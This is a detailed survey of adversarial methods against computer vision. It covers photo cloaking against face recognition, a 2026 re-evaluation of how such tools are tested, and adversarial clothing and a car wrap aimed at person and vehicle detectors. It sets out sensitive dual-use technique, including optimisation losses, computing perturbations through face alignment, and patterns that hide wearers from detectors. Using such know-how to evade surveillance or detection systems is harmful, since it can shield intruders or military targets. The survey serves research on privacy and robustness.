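Fawkes and LowKey both leave visible marks, though Shan and colleagues had described Fawkes's changes as imperceptible. Cherepanova's group found that Fawkes could add something like a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the skin's texture and added spots. When they made LowKey's changes somewhat fainter, Amazon's top-50 rate rose to 17.2%. The group suspected that nobody can fool a leading recogniser without visible changes.

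### The recogniser moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that better perturbations cannot make this approach work. Once an operator has copied a photograph, its owner can no longer change the perturbation, but the operator can still replace the recogniser. The perturbation therefore has to work against every model anyone will use for as long as the face remains recognisable, which can be a decade.

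The order is reversed for patterned glasses, because the operator has to install a recogniser before the wearer can adapt the pattern to it. However, the operator can search stored footage again later.

The group tested Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person had altered all their online pictures, and the recogniser gave each new picture the name attached to its nearest neighbour in the gallery. WebFace, an ordinary recogniser, misidentified these people 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection.

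The researchers then adapted WebFace. They ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the network to give altered and unaltered pictures of a person the same name. Afterwards it recognised people who had altered their photographs as reliably as everyone else. Ordinary adversarial training is harder because the attacker can compute a new perturbation after each change to the model, while the perturbations in these photographs were already fixed.

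They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. The detector found 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of those it flagged were altered. An operator could use such a detector to discard altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones. The group points out that police might also take an interest in people who try to hide.

An operator who knows nothing about the tools can wait for better recognisers. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, caused many errors only in WebFace, the model it used to compute its perturbations, which probably helps explain why it did poorly compared with LowKey. A new version in April 2021 fooled several established recognisers but failed against MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

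These results are weaker evidence that protection wears off over time than they may seem. MagFace appeared a month before the new version of Fawkes, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so Fawkes and LowKey failed because their perturbations did not transfer to models that already existed. A test on ImageNet photographs gives better evidence. The group computed perturbations on four networks that had been among the best in 2015. The altered pictures fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

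Updating Fawkes did not protect pictures altered with the old version. The new version made one recogniser err on every search, but when half of a person's pictures had the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate fell to 6%.

### Partial protection, higher costs and old photographs

Shan's group acknowledged that someone might later find a way around Fawkes, and Cherepanova's group acknowledged that a specially built system might get around LowKey. People who would post their photographs anyway may still delay being recognised, or avoid it if the operator never updates the system. But they usually can't check whether the protection works, because they have no access to the recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about people who post photographs only because they trust the tool, and who end up with less privacy than before.

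Another reply is that the tools make surveillance more expensive. Clearview would have to pay to compute new embeddings for some 70 billion pictures before it could use a new recogniser on all of them. But it would have the same expense with any upgrade, and a single upgrade can defeat the perturbations of everyone who used the same tool.

A face recognition system can be made robust to altered photographs without losing accuracy on unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit's group ran MagFace first and used a more robust model only when MagFace's match had low confidence. On unaltered pictures, the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and needed the second model less than 2% of the time.

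A tool could make adaptation harder by giving each user a secret, random kind of perturbation, so that training a recogniser on one person's altered pictures would not help it with another's. Radiya-Dixit's group calls designing such a tool an open problem. The tool would still not protect anyone against a recogniser that is better in general.

The experiments may have made the operator's task easier than it would be in practice, because the pictures came from curated collections and only one person at a time used a protection tool. In other ways, the experiments favoured the protected person. The group used faces of a fixed size that it had already aligned, so the perturbations did not have to remain effective after an unknown system prepared the image. It also counted only the first match, whereas police might use a longer list of candidates.

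The hardest objection to answer is that unaltered photographs are already online. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, a single unaltered picture in the gallery was enough to undo much of the protection. Schemes such as *FoggySight* (2020) and Shan's second account try to crowd out these pictures with decoys, but an operator can avoid the decoys by using only photographs from before the first protection tools appeared. Clearview also collects news pictures and mugshots, which their subjects never had a chance to alter. Alteration can therefore mainly protect people with few or no identifiable photographs online, such as children whose parents have posted none, and only if they keep it that way.

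Radiya-Dixit's group concludes that people need legislation rather than altered photographs. A deletion order could cover scraped pictures that people can no longer alter, if a court could enforce it against a company abroad.

### Makeup and changed expressions

Later methods mostly try to make the alteration look acceptable. AMT-GAN, from 2022, copies the makeup in a reference picture onto the user's face with a generative adversarial network, a generator that learns by competing with a network that tries to spot its fakes. DiffAM, from 2024, does this with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in steps. While the software applies the makeup, it also moves the embedding towards another person's. With x' for the edited photograph, v for a picture of that person and M surrogate recognisers, a typical identity loss is

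minimise (1/M) Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(Eᵢ(x'), Eᵢ(v)) ]

A second loss controls the makeup. DiffPrivate also uses a diffusion model to edit the photograph. MASQUE adds makeup that the user describes in words, and aims to prevent recognition without imitating another person.

Le and Woo (2026), in *Machine Pareidolia*, object that makeup often looks unnatural on men and on people with darker skin. Their method, MAP, changes the facial expression instead. It uses CLIP to compare the change in the picture with the change in meaning from "a photo of face" to a description such as a photo of a happy face.

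The identity and expression losses can conflict. Suppose the expression gradient is (1, 0) and the identity gradient is (−1, 1). The −1 would undo progress on the expression, so MAP removes it and uses (0, 1) for the identity. It also removes the part of the expression gradient that conflicts with the identity gradient. Le and Woo report success rates up to 11% higher than those of earlier methods in black-box tests. But someone who posts a wedding photograph may not want software to change their expression.

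*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the success rates that an earlier paper reported for such methods on four recognisers. AMT-GAN averages 29.5%, less than the 45.5% for ordinary PGD. DiffAM averages 75.6%, ranging from 63% to 90%.

These figures measure impersonation, which is weak evidence of protection. Yahn's group ran a version of the test with only one photograph of each of the 1,000 people, so it could not show whether an altered photograph still matched others of the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues have since re-scored similar methods with the difference between impersonation and protection in mind.

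Measures of visible quality also rank the methods differently. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, DiffAM scores 0.88 and TIP-IM, an older method that adds pixel noise, scores 0.92. On LPIPS, where lower is better, DiffAM does better, with 0.14 to TIP-IM's 0.18. Neither measure shows whether a person would be happy to post the result.

### One mask for every photograph

Computing a new perturbation for each picture takes time. LowKey needed 32 seconds per photograph on a graphics card, and Fawkes 54. Some later tools compute a single mask for each person, which the user can add to any of their photographs almost instantly. Earlier versions needed many pictures of the user. FaceCloak, the method that Yahn and colleagues developed, needs one:

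1. An image generator takes the embedding of the user's photograph and produces eight artificial pictures of the same face, with different poses, expressions and lighting.
2. The software finds the pictures in a gallery whose embeddings are nearest to and farthest from the user's. In ten steps similar to PGD, it computes one mask δ that moves all eight artificial faces away from the nearest picture and towards the farthest.
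3. The user adds δ to each photograph before posting it.

The group tested this on 500 people, with 10,000 pictures of strangers in the gallery. A trial counted as a success if the closest match to the altered photograph was somebody else. FaceCloak succeeded in 85 to 88% of trials on average, depending on the surrogate, compared with 77 to 82% for the best earlier mask. In about a fifth of trials, the right person was still among the five closest matches to the photograph FaceCloak had altered.

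Some of this lead may come from a larger perturbation. The methods nominally shared a budget of ε = 8, but FaceCloak allowed changes of up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely textured areas. Without this extra budget and a further refinement, it succeeded 76.6% of the time. Adding only the extra budget around the facial features raised that to 85.8%. The group also copied the earlier methods' results from their original papers instead of rerunning the methods.

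FaceCloak's masks generally kept working after JPEG compression, blur and changes in brightness, though their effect varied with the recogniser. The tests did not include a commercial service or an operator who first cleans the photographs with a diffusion model.

A fixed mask puts the same pattern in every picture a person protects, which may also make those pictures match one another. A stranger could then copy one from a profile and use it to search for the rest. The FaceCloak tests did not cover this case, because they compared altered photographs with unaltered ones. *Protego* (2025) addresses it with a mask that adapts to the pose and expression in each picture, and with a loss term that makes the protected pictures' embeddings differ.

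In the *Protego* tests, searches retrieved 71.7% of the matching pictures without protection and 18.1% with the full method. Without the term that keeps protected pictures apart, the rate rose to 78.5%, so the mask made the person easier to find than no mask did.

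## The 2026 re-test of photo protection on realistic face-recognition systems

Papers on altered photographs often report very high success rates. For instance, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) report 92% in *DiffAM* against a recogniser that they had not used to compute the perturbations. Parlayıcı and colleagues (November 2026) accept such figures as measurements but argue that the tests differ from real face recognition in two ways. Most tests gave the network the whole photograph or a rough box around the face, whereas a real system would give it an aligned crop. They also used match thresholds copied from older papers.

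### Thirteen methods and one set of thresholds

The group examined thirteen protection methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the evaluation code wherever the developers had released it. Only the evaluation of TIP-IM, the earliest method, located the facial landmarks and aligned the face. The evaluation of Adv-Makeup, also from 2021, used whole pictures from a pre-aligned collection. Of the eleven later evaluations, six shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, and four cropped it to a face detector's box. The paper on the remaining method, Adv-CPG, does not document this step.

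Some of the code was inconsistent within a single project. The code for CLIP2Protect, a makeup method from 2023, measured success on the cropped face but saved the uncropped picture for the user to post. Another method's code cropped the photograph to a box when testing impersonation but used the whole photograph when testing dodging.

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard recognisers. The earliest copy the group could date is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021, and seven later programs repeat them to six decimal places. None of the papers explains where the values came from.

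Results from different papers were not comparable even when the papers used the same threshold. Sun and colleagues list a 77.0% success rate for the makeup method AMT-GAN against the recogniser IRSE50. The Adv-CPG paper lists 53.3% for the same method, recogniser, photo collection and threshold.

### The same files through both pipelines

Parlayıcı's group altered 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection, and tested them on the four standard recognisers. For each recogniser, they computed the perturbations on the other three, so the target was always a black box, and they averaged the four results. To score dodging, they compared each altered photograph with its original.

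They then ran the same altered files through both pipelines, setting each pipeline's threshold to give a 1% false-accept rate. MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, could change every pixel by up to 16/255. It succeeded 54.8% of the time on whole photographs but only 24.4% on aligned crops. The group's own earlier method sets a different limit for each pixel and concentrates the changes on the face. Its success rate fell from 92.9% on whole photographs to 86.0% on aligned crops.

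The size of the first drop depends on how pixel values were scaled for FaceNet, one of the surrogates. The original test used scaling meant for a different kind of network. When the group corrected this and repeated the test on 300 photographs, MI-FGSM lost 36% of its measured success instead of 56%.

### Why resizing does more damage than cropping

An obvious explanation is that alignment cuts away part of the perturbation along with the background. To check this, the group introduced the steps of the aligned pipeline one at a time on 300 photographs. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points:

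| Step | MI-FGSM | Budget-allocating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resizing at the new scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks displaced by the perturbation | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

The individual figures depend somewhat on the order of the steps, but resizing clearly matters most. The photographs were 256 pixels wide. The usual test shrinks the full width to 112 pixels, or one pixel for every 2.3 in the photograph. Alignment first selects a region about 199 pixels wide and shrinks that to 112, or one pixel for every 1.8. The face therefore reaches the network 1.28 times as large as in the usual test, and the perturbation is sampled at a different rate from the one it was computed for.

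The last step helps the person in the photograph, because the perturbation shifts the detector's landmark estimates by about 2.6 pixels, which slightly misaligns the crop and makes the face harder to recognise.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that a shifted crop weakens protection. They computed perturbations on one face detector's crop and tested them on another's. In the worst case, LowKey's success fell from 100% to 22% with the same recognition network. The perturbations were fitted to one crop, so any other crop disturbed them. The researchers also left out alignment, which would have made the crops from different detectors more alike.

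### The half-pixel test

Parlayıcı and colleagues next kept the scale and crop fixed and shifted only the points where the resizing step samples the photograph, by half a pixel of the small output image, or about 1.1 pixels of the original. MI-FGSM's success rate on the IR152 recogniser fell from 66% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser.

A simplified example shows how such a tiny shift can matter. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 from one pixel to the next, and resizing keeps every second pixel. The network then receives +16 everywhere. If the sampling points move by one pixel, it receives −16 everywhere, the opposite of what the attacker intended. A smooth perturbation that takes 20 pixels to rise and fall looks almost the same after the shift. Real resizing blends neighbouring pixels, but the result for a fine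 pattern still depends on exactly where the samples fall.

MI-FGSM's perturbations are mostly fine detail, while those of the budget-allocating attack are mostly smooth. To test whether the fine detail made MI-FGSM sensitive to a half-pixel shift, the group computed its perturbations on a coarse grid of 64 × 64 values and enlarged them to the size of the photograph. The shift then caused a loss of 1.2 points instead of 30.

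Smooth perturbations have a different weakness, which is sensitivity to the size of the face. On IR152, the budget-allocating attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on aligned crops at the scale the group had computed it for, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times as large, and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times as large.

Smooth perturbations spread evenly over the photograph also gave poor protection. In a further experiment, they succeeded on only 31.5% of aligned crops, compared with 38.4% for fine ones. Concentrating the same average perturbation budget on the face raised the rates to 87.6% for smooth perturbations and 86.0% for fine ones. Part of that gain may come from allowing larger changes there, up to 32 steps out of 255 instead of 16.

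The shared resizing grid also makes perturbations seem to transfer between models better than they do. Three of the four recognisers take 112 × 112-pixel images as input, so in the usual test they sample a photograph at the same points, while FaceNet takes 160 × 160. In the main experiment, MI-FGSM lost 53 points on IR152 after the switch to aligned crops, but less than 3 on FaceNet. When the group made FaceNet use the 112-pixel grid in a separate test, the loss on FaceNet rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

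If a perturbation works best on the grid for which it was computed, the usual test should underrate a method designed for aligned crops. Parlayıcı's group recorded this prediction before testing TIP-IM, which Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*. The group computed the perturbation on the aligned face and pasted the result back into the photograph. TIP-IM succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops, so the usual test can also rank methods in the wrong order.

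### The paired cosine shift

A drop in success rate is a poor measure of how much the pipeline matters. With a budget of 8/255, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 3.2% of whole photographs, so its success rate could fall by at most 3.2 points, and it fell by 2.7 on aligned crops. With 16/255, the rate fell by 22.2 points. With 32/255, it fell by only 5.2 points from 96.3%, because most photographs were so far below the threshold that they stayed below it.

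Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarities directly. Let cos_w be the similarity between the altered photograph and the original when the network receives both whole, and cos_a the similarity when it receives both as aligned crops. With thresholds τ_w and τ_a, the person escapes a match by a margin of τ_w − cos_w in the first case and τ_a − cos_a in the second. Moving from whole photographs to aligned crops changes the margin by

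(τ_a − τ_w) − (cos_a − cos_w)

For an unaltered photograph, both similarities are 1 and only the first bracket remains. That bracket reflects the two thresholds and has nothing to do with protection, so the group subtracts it. The result is the paired cosine shift:

paired cosine shift = cos_w − cos_a

A negative value means that the altered photograph resembles the original more closely on a realistic system than in the usual test. For the three budgets above, the shifts were −0.030, −0.037 and −0.028, so the pipeline's effect was nearly constant, while the loss in success rate varied eightfold.

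The formula does not include a threshold, so a reader can reject the group's choice of thresholds and still accept that the pipeline matters. But the shift does not show whether a system will recognise anyone, because that depends on the threshold. In most tests, MobileFace also moved in the opposite direction from the other three recognisers, which the group can only partly explain.

### One threshold, two opposite errors

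To set a threshold for a false-accept rate of 1%, a researcher compares many pairs of strangers and picks the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. The group did this with 500 unaltered photographs, once for each pipeline:

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Correct for whole photographs | Correct for aligned crops | False accepts with copied threshold, whole | False accepts with copied threshold, aligned |
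|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 0.179 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 0.271 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

A network rates whole photographs of different people as more similar than aligned face crops, because whole photographs share framing and background. Whole photographs therefore need a higher similarity threshold. The copied thresholds are much closer to correct for aligned crops, but the methods that copied them did not use aligned crops.

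The copied thresholds are too low, so they make dodging look less effective than it is and impersonation look more effective. Suppose that MobileFace, given a whole photograph, computes a similarity of 0.35 between an altered picture and its owner. Under the copied threshold of 0.302 this is a match and the dodge fails, but under the correct threshold of 0.402 the dodge succeeds. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to a person the method is trying to imitate, the copied threshold wrongly counts the impersonation as a success.

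Most of the field's headline figures are for impersonation. The group ran the released versions of AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scored the results on the usual input. Correcting the threshold alone reduced AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. With correct thresholds, switching to aligned crops made no clear difference to AMT-GAN's rate and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 percentage points, almost entirely because of MobileFace. The evidence that the usual, incorrect input inflates results is therefore limited to dodging.

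*Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the earlier paper that introduced AMT-GAN, already contained a hint of the threshold problem. At thresholds meant to accept 1% of strangers, MobileFace matched 12.7% of the unaltered photographs to the person the method would later try to imitate, and IRSE50 matched 7.3%. There were only four such people, so the high rates may simply be due to one of them resembling many others.

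The DiffAM result needs more caution because the starting figure Parlayıcı's group obtained, 31.6%, was already far below the published average of 75.8%. DiffAM's own scoring code gave almost the same result on the group's images, so the difference must arise when the software generates the images. Sun and colleagues had reported averages of 76 to 79% for five makeup styles. Parlayıcı's group got 34 to 53% with five styles named in the released code and could not explain the rest of the gap.

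AMT-GAN's results are even lower for dodging than for impersonation. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) tested it on aligned faces, and it protected only 2 to 6% of photographs, depending on the recogniser and the photo collection. MI-FGSM protected 2 to 16%, though with a budget of only 8/255. Zhou and others, whose experiments had separated the two goals, proposed a method in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that aims to achieve both at once.

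### Computing the perturbation through the alignment step

The remedy is to include alignment in the computation. If A is the operation that rotates, scales and crops the face, the attacker who wants to dodge solves

choose δ to minimise cos(E(A(x + δ)), E(A(x)))

within the usual budget. Rotation and resizing are smooth operations, so the gradient can pass from the embedding back through A to the pixels of the full photograph. Cherepanova and colleagues had already done this in LowKey in 2021, but later methods mostly dropped it.

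Parlayıcı's group kept the attack the same but added two precautions. Detectors place facial landmarks differently, by about 3.2 pixels for the two the group used, so the group moved the landmarks slightly at random in every round. In about half the rounds, they also used the whole photograph instead of the aligned crop, in case an operator does not align faces.

The next table gives dodging success on aligned crops in the laboratory and on two commercial services, which prepare the photographs themselves:

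| Target | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM through alignment | Budget-allocating | Budget-allocating through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard recognisers | 24.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Three newer recognisers | 1.9% | 47.3% | 35.1% | 83.9% |
| Face++ | 13.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |

About half of the budget-allocating attack's improvement on the standard recognisers came from varying the scale at random, a precaution similar to the one Croft's group had proposed, while the rest required the actual alignment. The results were nearly the same with a face detector not used in the computation.

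The three newer recognisers are a harder test because the four standard ones date from 2016 to 2019 and each had served as a surrogate for the others. The usual test would have been badly misleading for them, since it gave MI-FGSM a success rate of 40.9%, compared with 1.9% on aligned crops. To rule out an error in its own alignment code, the group also ran photographs through the complete software that came with these recognisers, and the large drop remained.

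Newer surrogates also help. Adding one modern recogniser to the four old ones raised MI-FGSM's success through alignment from 60.3% to 86.0% on the strongest of the newer targets, which was not among the surrogates.

The commercial tests used only about 100 photographs each, and the Amazon figures depend heavily on the threshold for a match. They use a similarity score of 80, which Amazon documents as a match. None of the 300 pairs of strangers the group tested scored above 10, so an operator could choose a far lower threshold with few false matches. At a threshold of 10, perturbations computed through alignment protected only 9% of photographs with MI-FGSM and 21% with the budget-allocating attack.

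### What the success rate leaves out for a user

These rates come from comparing each altered photograph only with its own original. An operator would normally have other pictures of the person, so the group repeated the test with 142 people and up to nine other photographs of each. In this test, a dodge succeeded only if the altered photograph matched none of them. MI-FGSM still did 27.5 points worse on aligned crops than on whole photographs, and computing the perturbation through the alignment step still removed nearly all of that difference.

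Unlike Cherepanova's group, which had tested LowKey by searching a large database of different people, the group did not run such a search. In that kind of search, a person may still appear among the 50 closest matches even if their photograph falls below the match threshold.

People also post more than one photograph, and a single match may be enough to identify them. The best average on the newer recognisers was an 83.9% chance of a picture escaping recognition. If that chance were independent for each picture, all ten of a person's pictures would escape only about 17% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since some faces may be harder to protect than others, but the rate for a single picture clearly overstates the protection of a whole profile.

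The altered photographs were 256 pixels wide, much smaller than those from a phone. LowKey, which also computed its perturbations through alignment, had protected full-size pictures far less well than small ones. The study did not test the protection against an operator who trains a recogniser on altered photographs, so it does not show how long the protection would last.

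## Patterned clothing, car wraps and number plates against surveillance cameras

A surveillance system has to find a person or car in an image before it can identify anyone. It does this with an object detector, which marks where things are and labels each one. A pattern that hides a whole person or car targets this step.

### Boxes, scores and a cut-off

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked a popular detector called YOLOv2. It reduces a picture to a grid 32 times coarser than the original, so a frame of 416 × 416 pixels becomes 13 × 13 cells. Each cell proposes five boxes, which makes 845 proposals per frame, most of them around nothing of interest. Every proposal includes the position and size of the box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object at all) and a class score for each kind of object. The detector's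 confidence that a box contains a person is

confidence = objectness × class score for "person"

The software reports only boxes whose confidence is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4, and a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.90 and a class score of 0.95. The confidence is the product of the two, about 0.86, so the software reports a person. If a pattern on the pedestrian's coat lowers the objectness to 0.40, the confidence falls to 0.38 and the software drops the box.

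Alarms, head counts, tracking and searchable logs all depend on the detector's remaining boxes. A pedestrian without a box is missing from all of these, but anyone who watches the video can still see them. The exception is a camera that saves a picture only when the detector finds something, because a missed detection then leaves no picture to review.

A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around the same person and reports the person if any one of them scores above the cut-off. The attacker therefore has to lower the highest score in the frame rather than the average.

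### A patch on a piece of cardboard

Thys's group wanted a printed square, about 40 cm across, that would hide whoever held it. For a patch δ, they solved

minimise (highest objectness in the picture) + α · NPS(δ) + β · TV(δ)

The last two terms, weighted by α and β, penalise unprintable colours and abrupt jumps in colour, much as Sharif's group had done for glasses. The researchers ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto the middle of each person it found. They varied the patch's angle, size and brightness at random, as in expectation over transformation, and adjusted its colours to lower the score.

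They also tried lowering the class score, or the product of the two scores. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still found at a cut-off of 0.4:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the class score | 78% |
| Lowers both scores | 39% |
| Lowers objectness | 26% |

The 100% figure results from counting only people YOLOv2 had found in the unaltered photographs. The noise patch is a useful control because it hid 13% of people just by covering part of them. Attacking the class score tended to make the detector label the person as some other object instead of removing the box. One patch that lowered both scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector apparently classified it as one.

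All these figures come from patches that the researchers pasted into photographs digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but did not measure a success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

Their example of a user was an intruder who sneaks past a security camera behind a piece of cardboard, rather than someone protecting their privacy. They suggested that a T-shirt could have the same effect.

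### A T-shirt that bends

Cardboard stays flat, but a shirt creases with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured this by printing a checkerboard on a shirt and filming a person walking in it. The corners of the squares showed how each part of the fabric moved from one frame to the next. To fill in the movement between corners, the group used a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly:

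shift(p) = a₀ + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + Σ cᵢ · U(distance from p to corner i), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates p₁ and p₂. The first three terms move, stretch or tilt the whole sheet, and each corner adds a bulge or dent. While computing the pattern, Xu's group applied many such deformations to it, along with the usual changes in angle and light.

They printed the result on a white T-shirt and filmed new videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. For comparison, they printed a patch made by Thys's method on the same kind of shirt, and a pattern of their own that they had computed without the bending. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer:

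| Pattern | YOLOv2, simulated | YOLOv2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Without bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| With bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the creases clearly helped, but YOLOv2 still detected the wearer of the best shirt in 43% of frames, and a shirt has to work in nearly all of them to evade detection. The confidence threshold for counting a detection was also 0.7, much higher than in Thys's test, so a box with a confidence of 0.6 counted as a miss.

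The real shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. The rate was 32% when the wearer sat down, which covered part of the pattern. Busy backgrounds were less of a problem, and the shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a crowded crossroads. It worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees to the side. Its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Many street cameras are more than 7 metres away, and at that distance the pattern no longer showed up clearly.

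A shirt pattern computed against only one of the two detectors, YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, hid its wearer from the other in only 10 to 13% of simulated frames, so the group computed patterns against both at once. Minimising the average of the two losses gave 60% success on YOLOv2 but 32% on Faster R-CNN, because the optimiser improved mostly against YOLOv2, which was easier to fool. Giving more weight to whichever detector was currently harder to fool changed the rates to 53% and 47%. This is better for someone who does not know which detector a camera runs, although it still assumes that the camera runs one of these two.

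Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments in a pattern that works whichever part of it is in the camera's view. T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the printed cloth fooled person detectors from several directions. The pattern also makes the wearer more conspicuous to other people.

### A black shirt until it warms up

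In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a shirt with an adversarial pattern that the wearer can reveal or hide. They presented it at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2026. The shirt looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer switches on thin heating pads underneath. At about 30 °C, a layer of dye turns transparent and reveals the coloured pattern beneath it. The pattern appears within 50 seconds and fades again as the fabric cools.

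Many security cameras record infrared at night, and the heating pads also confuse detectors that work on heat images by making warm shapes on the wearer's chest. The group first optimised the pads' outline for the infrared detector, then the colours inside that outline for the visible-light one.

The researchers filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street, and report a success rate above 80%. In their simulations, at the same cut-off of 0.5, the pattern hid 80 to 89% of people in one collection of infrared images, depending on the detector. It hid only 38 to 54% in a standard collection of ordinary photographs.

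Long's real shirts did better than the simulated ones, which is odd because Xu's real shirt did about 15 points worse than in simulation. Some of the difference may arise because Long's group made shirts only from the ten patterns that did best in simulation. Infrared successes may also have raised the overall figure. For an ordinary daylight camera, I would put more weight on the simulated rates.

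The shirt fooled the visible-light detector at up to 30 metres and at angles within 35 degrees. This is much further than Xu's 4 metres, probably in part because the camera was sharper. The dye begins to clear at 28 °C, so a hot afternoon could reveal the pattern when the wearer doesn't intend it, though the makers can choose a dye that clears at a higher temperature. The group presents the shirt as privacy protection, but several members work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and a garment that hides people from heat cameras on demand has obvious military uses.

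### noRecognition: from simulation to a Flock camera

In the summer of 2026, a project called noRecognition brought these ideas to a much larger public. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, had worked on it at home for a year. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he trained a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). The model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and changes it if the software still recognises what is underneath. He had run about 31 million such tests.

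Swearingen told reporters that his patterns could defeat all eleven open-source models he had tried, including software associated with Flock number-plate readers, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he says that beating any single model is "a solved problem for me", but he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. A person in the street needs such a pattern because they pass cameras that run different software and cannot change clothes between them.

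hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's summary of the project's research, lists the eleven models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. None of them was there to find vehicles. In simulation, full-coverage clothing hid people from one common person detector 90% of the time. Against a detector taken from the firmware of a commercial camera, it succeeded in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%.

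The project has a good control for clothing, a plain black garment of the same size. It subtracts the rate at which the black garment hides its wearer from the rate for the patterned one. If the black garment hides 10% of people and the patterned one hides 65%, the pattern's effect is 55 percentage points.

In the first public test, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. They presented the car on August 7, 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* reported that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. The article added that this was a single test and that the video had not yet been released.

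Donut Media's video appeared a few weeks later. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* reports that in the video, the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera takes and saves a picture only at 75% or above, so the wrap had to lower the confidence by a little over 15 points.

The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. When the team also covered the windows, the camera did not trigger. Carscoops attributes the wrap's earlier failures to other cues that Flock's cameras use, such as the wheels and the car's heat.

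The August claim was narrowly true, since a wrapped car did get past a Flock camera. But readers would have pictured a car they could drive, not one with its side windows covered. It is also unclear how much the pattern contributed, because covering the windows hides one of the most recognisable parts of a car, and plain vinyl might have had the same effect. A test with plain vinyl, equivalent to the black-garment control, would have settled this, but Carscoops doesn't describe one.

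The two accounts also differ on whether the camera saves an image. The August reports stressed that the camera still records everything and only the software fails. If Swearingen is right about the 75% rule, a Flock camera that does not trigger saves no picture, so a successful wrap would be more protective than he first suggested, and more troublesome for the police.

*Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) likewise found the results promising but saw significant gaps between simulation and real use. Buyers still backed Swearingen's line of T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters on Kickstarter, where he had asked for $5,000 and soon had more than $40,000. Each item gets its own pattern, and he keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them. This resembles the secret, personal perturbations that Radiya-Dixit's group had called an open problem for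 photographs. Keeping patterns secret might delay countermeasures, but an operator's own cameras will film the clothes as soon as people wear them.

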